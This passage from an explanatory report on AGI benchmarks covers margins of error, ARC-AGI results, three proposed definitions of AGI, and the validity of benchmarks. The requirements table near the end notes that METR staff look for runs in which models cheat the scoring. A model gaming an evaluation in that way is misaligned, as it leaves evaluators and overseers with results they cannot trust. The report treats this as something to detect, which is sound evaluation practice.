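For a score of 60% on 120 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 120) = 0.088, or about 9 points either way. The system's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 51% to 69%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,020 tasks.

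Comparing two systems takes more tasks, because both scores contain luck. If each system gets its own set of tasks and scores about 60%, the number needed for a difference *d* to be statistically significant is:

> tasks per system = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 ÷ *d*)²

For a difference of 3 points, this gives about 2,050 tasks. Even with that many, a study would miss a true 3-point difference about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap too small as often as too large. Giving both systems the same tasks helps a great deal, because luck in the choice of tasks then affects both scores, and only tasks that one system solves and the other fails count toward the difference.

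| Design, for a 3-point difference | Tasks for a measured gap to be significant | Tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, scores near 60% | 2,050 | 4,200 |
| Same tasks, different results on 20% of them | 850 | 1,740 |
| Same tasks, different results on 10% of them | 420 | 870 |

*FrontierMat* (2026), a materials research benchmark, shows both effects. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 58.4%. Its 2.3-point lead over GPT-6 Sol was not significant, but a problem-by-problem comparison confirmed its lead of about 6 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

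On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 solved about 115 of the 120 semi-private tasks. A method suited to scores near 100% gives an uncertainty interval from 91% to 98%. That interval is clearly above the average tester's score, but it is too wide to rank the leading models. More tasks would not correct a biased sample, and the human score also needs a margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results.

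### Three proposals for drawing the line

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Three proposals would at least make such a claim possible to check.

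Under the test Chollet proposed in December 2024, AGI will have arrived when nobody can make new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that this had not happened, and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores soon supported them. The test has no fixed set of tasks, so saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be enough to pass it. Designers would also have to try to make another such benchmark and fail.

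If a benchmark's designers can't find tasks that are easy for people but defeat an AI system, they may only have run out of ideas. If they invent 300 kinds of task that people find easy and the system handles them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such kinds would defeat it. But that estimate covers only the kinds of task those designers tend to invent, and a developer could train a model on everything the designers are likely to think of.

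The test can also understate progress, since a single odd weakness in vision could block a pass for years. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. One confirmed example of what he predicted would be enough to show that Astra had not passed the test.

A benchmark would also have to define "easy". The ARC-AGI-3 games were easy only in the sense that some people finished each one. If ARC-AGI-4 tests invention and most people find it hard, a low AI score on it won't count under Chollet's test.

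*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence and guides most modern intelligence tests. Ten abilities count for 10 points each, and a system must score 100 to meet the definition.

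| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for each ability, and graders manually assess whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Different graders may therefore reach different totals. To catch contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones.

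In August 2026, the project website published by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from the 2025 table for its frontier model. So Astra and its rivals have no published total.

Progress on ARC-AGI would hardly affect the total score. Working out rules counts toward induction, worth 4 points, and adaptation, worth 1. GPT-5 earned 2 of these 5 points, and even full marks for all on-the-spot reasoning would have raised its total only from 57 to 60. A system that couldn't work out rules at all could still score 95.

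*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this kind of sum because strength in one ability can hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to look at the whole profile. Their example is a system that scores 90 but in effect has amnesia, because it cannot form lasting memories. The problem affects partial scores more than the threshold of 100, which a system cannot reach if one of the abilities is missing.

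Workarounds are harder to rule out. A model can reread a long record of a conversation instead of storing memories, or search the web instead of recalling a fact. Hendrycks and colleagues say these workarounds mask a weakness. By that standard, the compaction that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3 may partly substitute for memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition leaves open whether a system may rely on prompting.

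Google DeepMind's proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, would compare AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The system and a large sample of adults would take the same hidden tests, and the result would be a profile showing the system's percentile among those adults for each faculty.

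Burnell and colleagues don't set a single pass mark. A system above the human median on every faculty would probably do well in many real settings, while one at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample. Even the lower standard is demanding, because few people are above the median on every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would.

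Such a profile could mislead if the tests failed to isolate the faculties, or if a system used a tool that the human sample didn't have. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do, not how, so a reliable shortcut would count as success unless the tests were varied enough to expose it. No system has a profile yet. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

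| Proposal | What would count as crossing | Main risk of a false pass | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet's test | Designers can no longer make tasks easy for people and hard for AI | Designers run out of ideas, or developers train on all of them | Not passed when Chollet and colleagues last judged it, in January |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten abilities | Workarounds that imitate a missing ability | No published total for a 2026 model |
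| Burnell and colleagues | Above the human median, or at the 99th percentile, on all ten faculties | Tests that don't isolate a faculty, or unequal tools | Many tests still to be built |

The third approach is best for assessing abstract reasoning alone, because it would measure how many people a system outperforms on that ability. Chollet's test is a good check on the results, since designers who look for failures may find some that a fixed set of tests misses.

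### Whether the line keeps moving

A common objection is that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field revised its standard after chess, Go and chatbots. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. If each success only leads to a harder test, no evidence could show that machines had caught up.

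Some of the disagreement comes from conflating two scales that Agüera y Arcas separates: how many things a system can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while an early language model could attempt many tasks but often did them poorly. Someone who says AGI arrived years ago and someone who says it still hasn't may agree about what the systems can do but disagree about which scale matters.

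Changing a test can also be right. When programs that could do nothing but play chess succeeded at it, they showed that chess was a flawed test of intelligence. A change is unfair only if the machine's success is the sole reason for it. Chollet's test requires new tasks by design, but its end point stays fixed, and his demand for efficient learning dates from 2019. So Joscha Bach, a researcher Musser quotes, is restating an old requirement when he objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet.

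Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, but answered Huang by citing ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, in which eight successes would count as strong evidence of generality. Forrester considers several of the tasks closer to superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage published them at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. But choosing between two existing standards after seeing the results creates much the same problem.

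A benchmark's designers should state in advance what score would count as success and what discovery would invalidate that score, and they should keep earlier thresholds on the record. AI passed the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2, and later benchmarks don't change that. Contrary to Huxiu's article, which argues that continuing disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, such disagreement proves very little, because people who use different definitions would disagree about any system.

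### Whether tests of people measure the same thing in machines

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists establish it partly by checking that scores predict performance on other tasks. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other mathematics, but a calculator isn't, so the test is evidence of broader mathematical ability only in the person. Matrix puzzles and ARC tasks might fail in the same way, because models may solve them using abilities that go together with abstract reasoning in people but not in models.

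The validity of AI benchmarks has had little scrutiny. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About a fifth of the benchmarks didn't define what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of their validity. The review doesn't include ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 or METR's time horizons, which appeared after the period it covered.

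Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, as their worked example. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. It is less clear that it measures logical reasoning, because a model also has to read the question and do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately and studying the errors. If most failures come from arithmetic, a higher score may show better arithmetic rather than better reasoning. On a grid puzzle, the equivalent side skill is writing out hundreds of cells without a mistake.

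In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If the tests measure what they claim to, two reasoning tests should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they didn't. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same ability. One benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

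This is good evidence against relying much on a benchmark's label, but it doesn't show that reasoning tests measure only knowledge. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything, which would make most rankings similar even if the tests measured different abilities. People who score well on one mental test also tend to score well on others, yet psychologists still distinguish the abilities. A study of models with similar overall ability would be more informative.

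Researchers can also check validity by testing AI systems. They can keep the rule and change the symbols, as in the studies of scrambled alphabets, or see whether a score on one abstract reasoning test predicts the score on another. The ARC-AGI results are mixed so far. The leading models do well on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but some less capable models do well only on the grids of ARC-AGI-2, so a high score there doesn't guarantee success in the games of ARC-AGI-3.

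A narrower claim can avoid part of the objection. "This system learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people" describes only performance, so it can be true even if the system works nothing like a human mind. The benchmark's validity becomes essential when someone uses the score to predict how the system will handle other new problems.

### The requirements applied

The ratings below concern claims about the best models of late 2026. A benchmark can help track progress without meeting every requirement, and METR never intended time horizons to isolate abstract reasoning.

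| Requirement | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks made after training | Partly met: hidden tasks, but older than the models and in a familiar format | Partly met: new to the models tested at launch, hidden but older than later ones | Partly met: METR added tasks in 2026, but some older ones are public |
| Stated human line from a fair sample | Partly met: about 400 testers, but a local sample and a pooled score of 100% | Partly met: clear baseline, but it leaves out players who failed | Partly met: skilled professionals, but many task lengths are estimates |
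| Same information and memory | Partly met: people see pictures, models usually get digits | Partly met: close with the provider adapter, not with the standard harness | Partly met: complete instructions, but a model's memory depends on its harness |
| Limits on cost and attempts | Met: two attempts and a spending limit | Partly met: limited moves, but Astra's runs exceeded the usual spending limit | Partly met: every attempt counts, but cost does not affect the horizon |
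| Evidence of the rule used | Not met: only the output grid counts | Partly met: later levels reuse earlier rules, and researchers can study replays | Partly met: METR's staff look for runs that cheat the scoring |
| Altered and unfamiliar formats | Not met: one grid format | Partly met: varied games, but one interface | Partly met: varied tasks, nearly all in software |
| Enough tasks | Partly met: 120 tasks separate models from the average person, but not from each other | Partly met: 55 games show large differences only | Not met for the strongest models: too few long tasks with measured human times |
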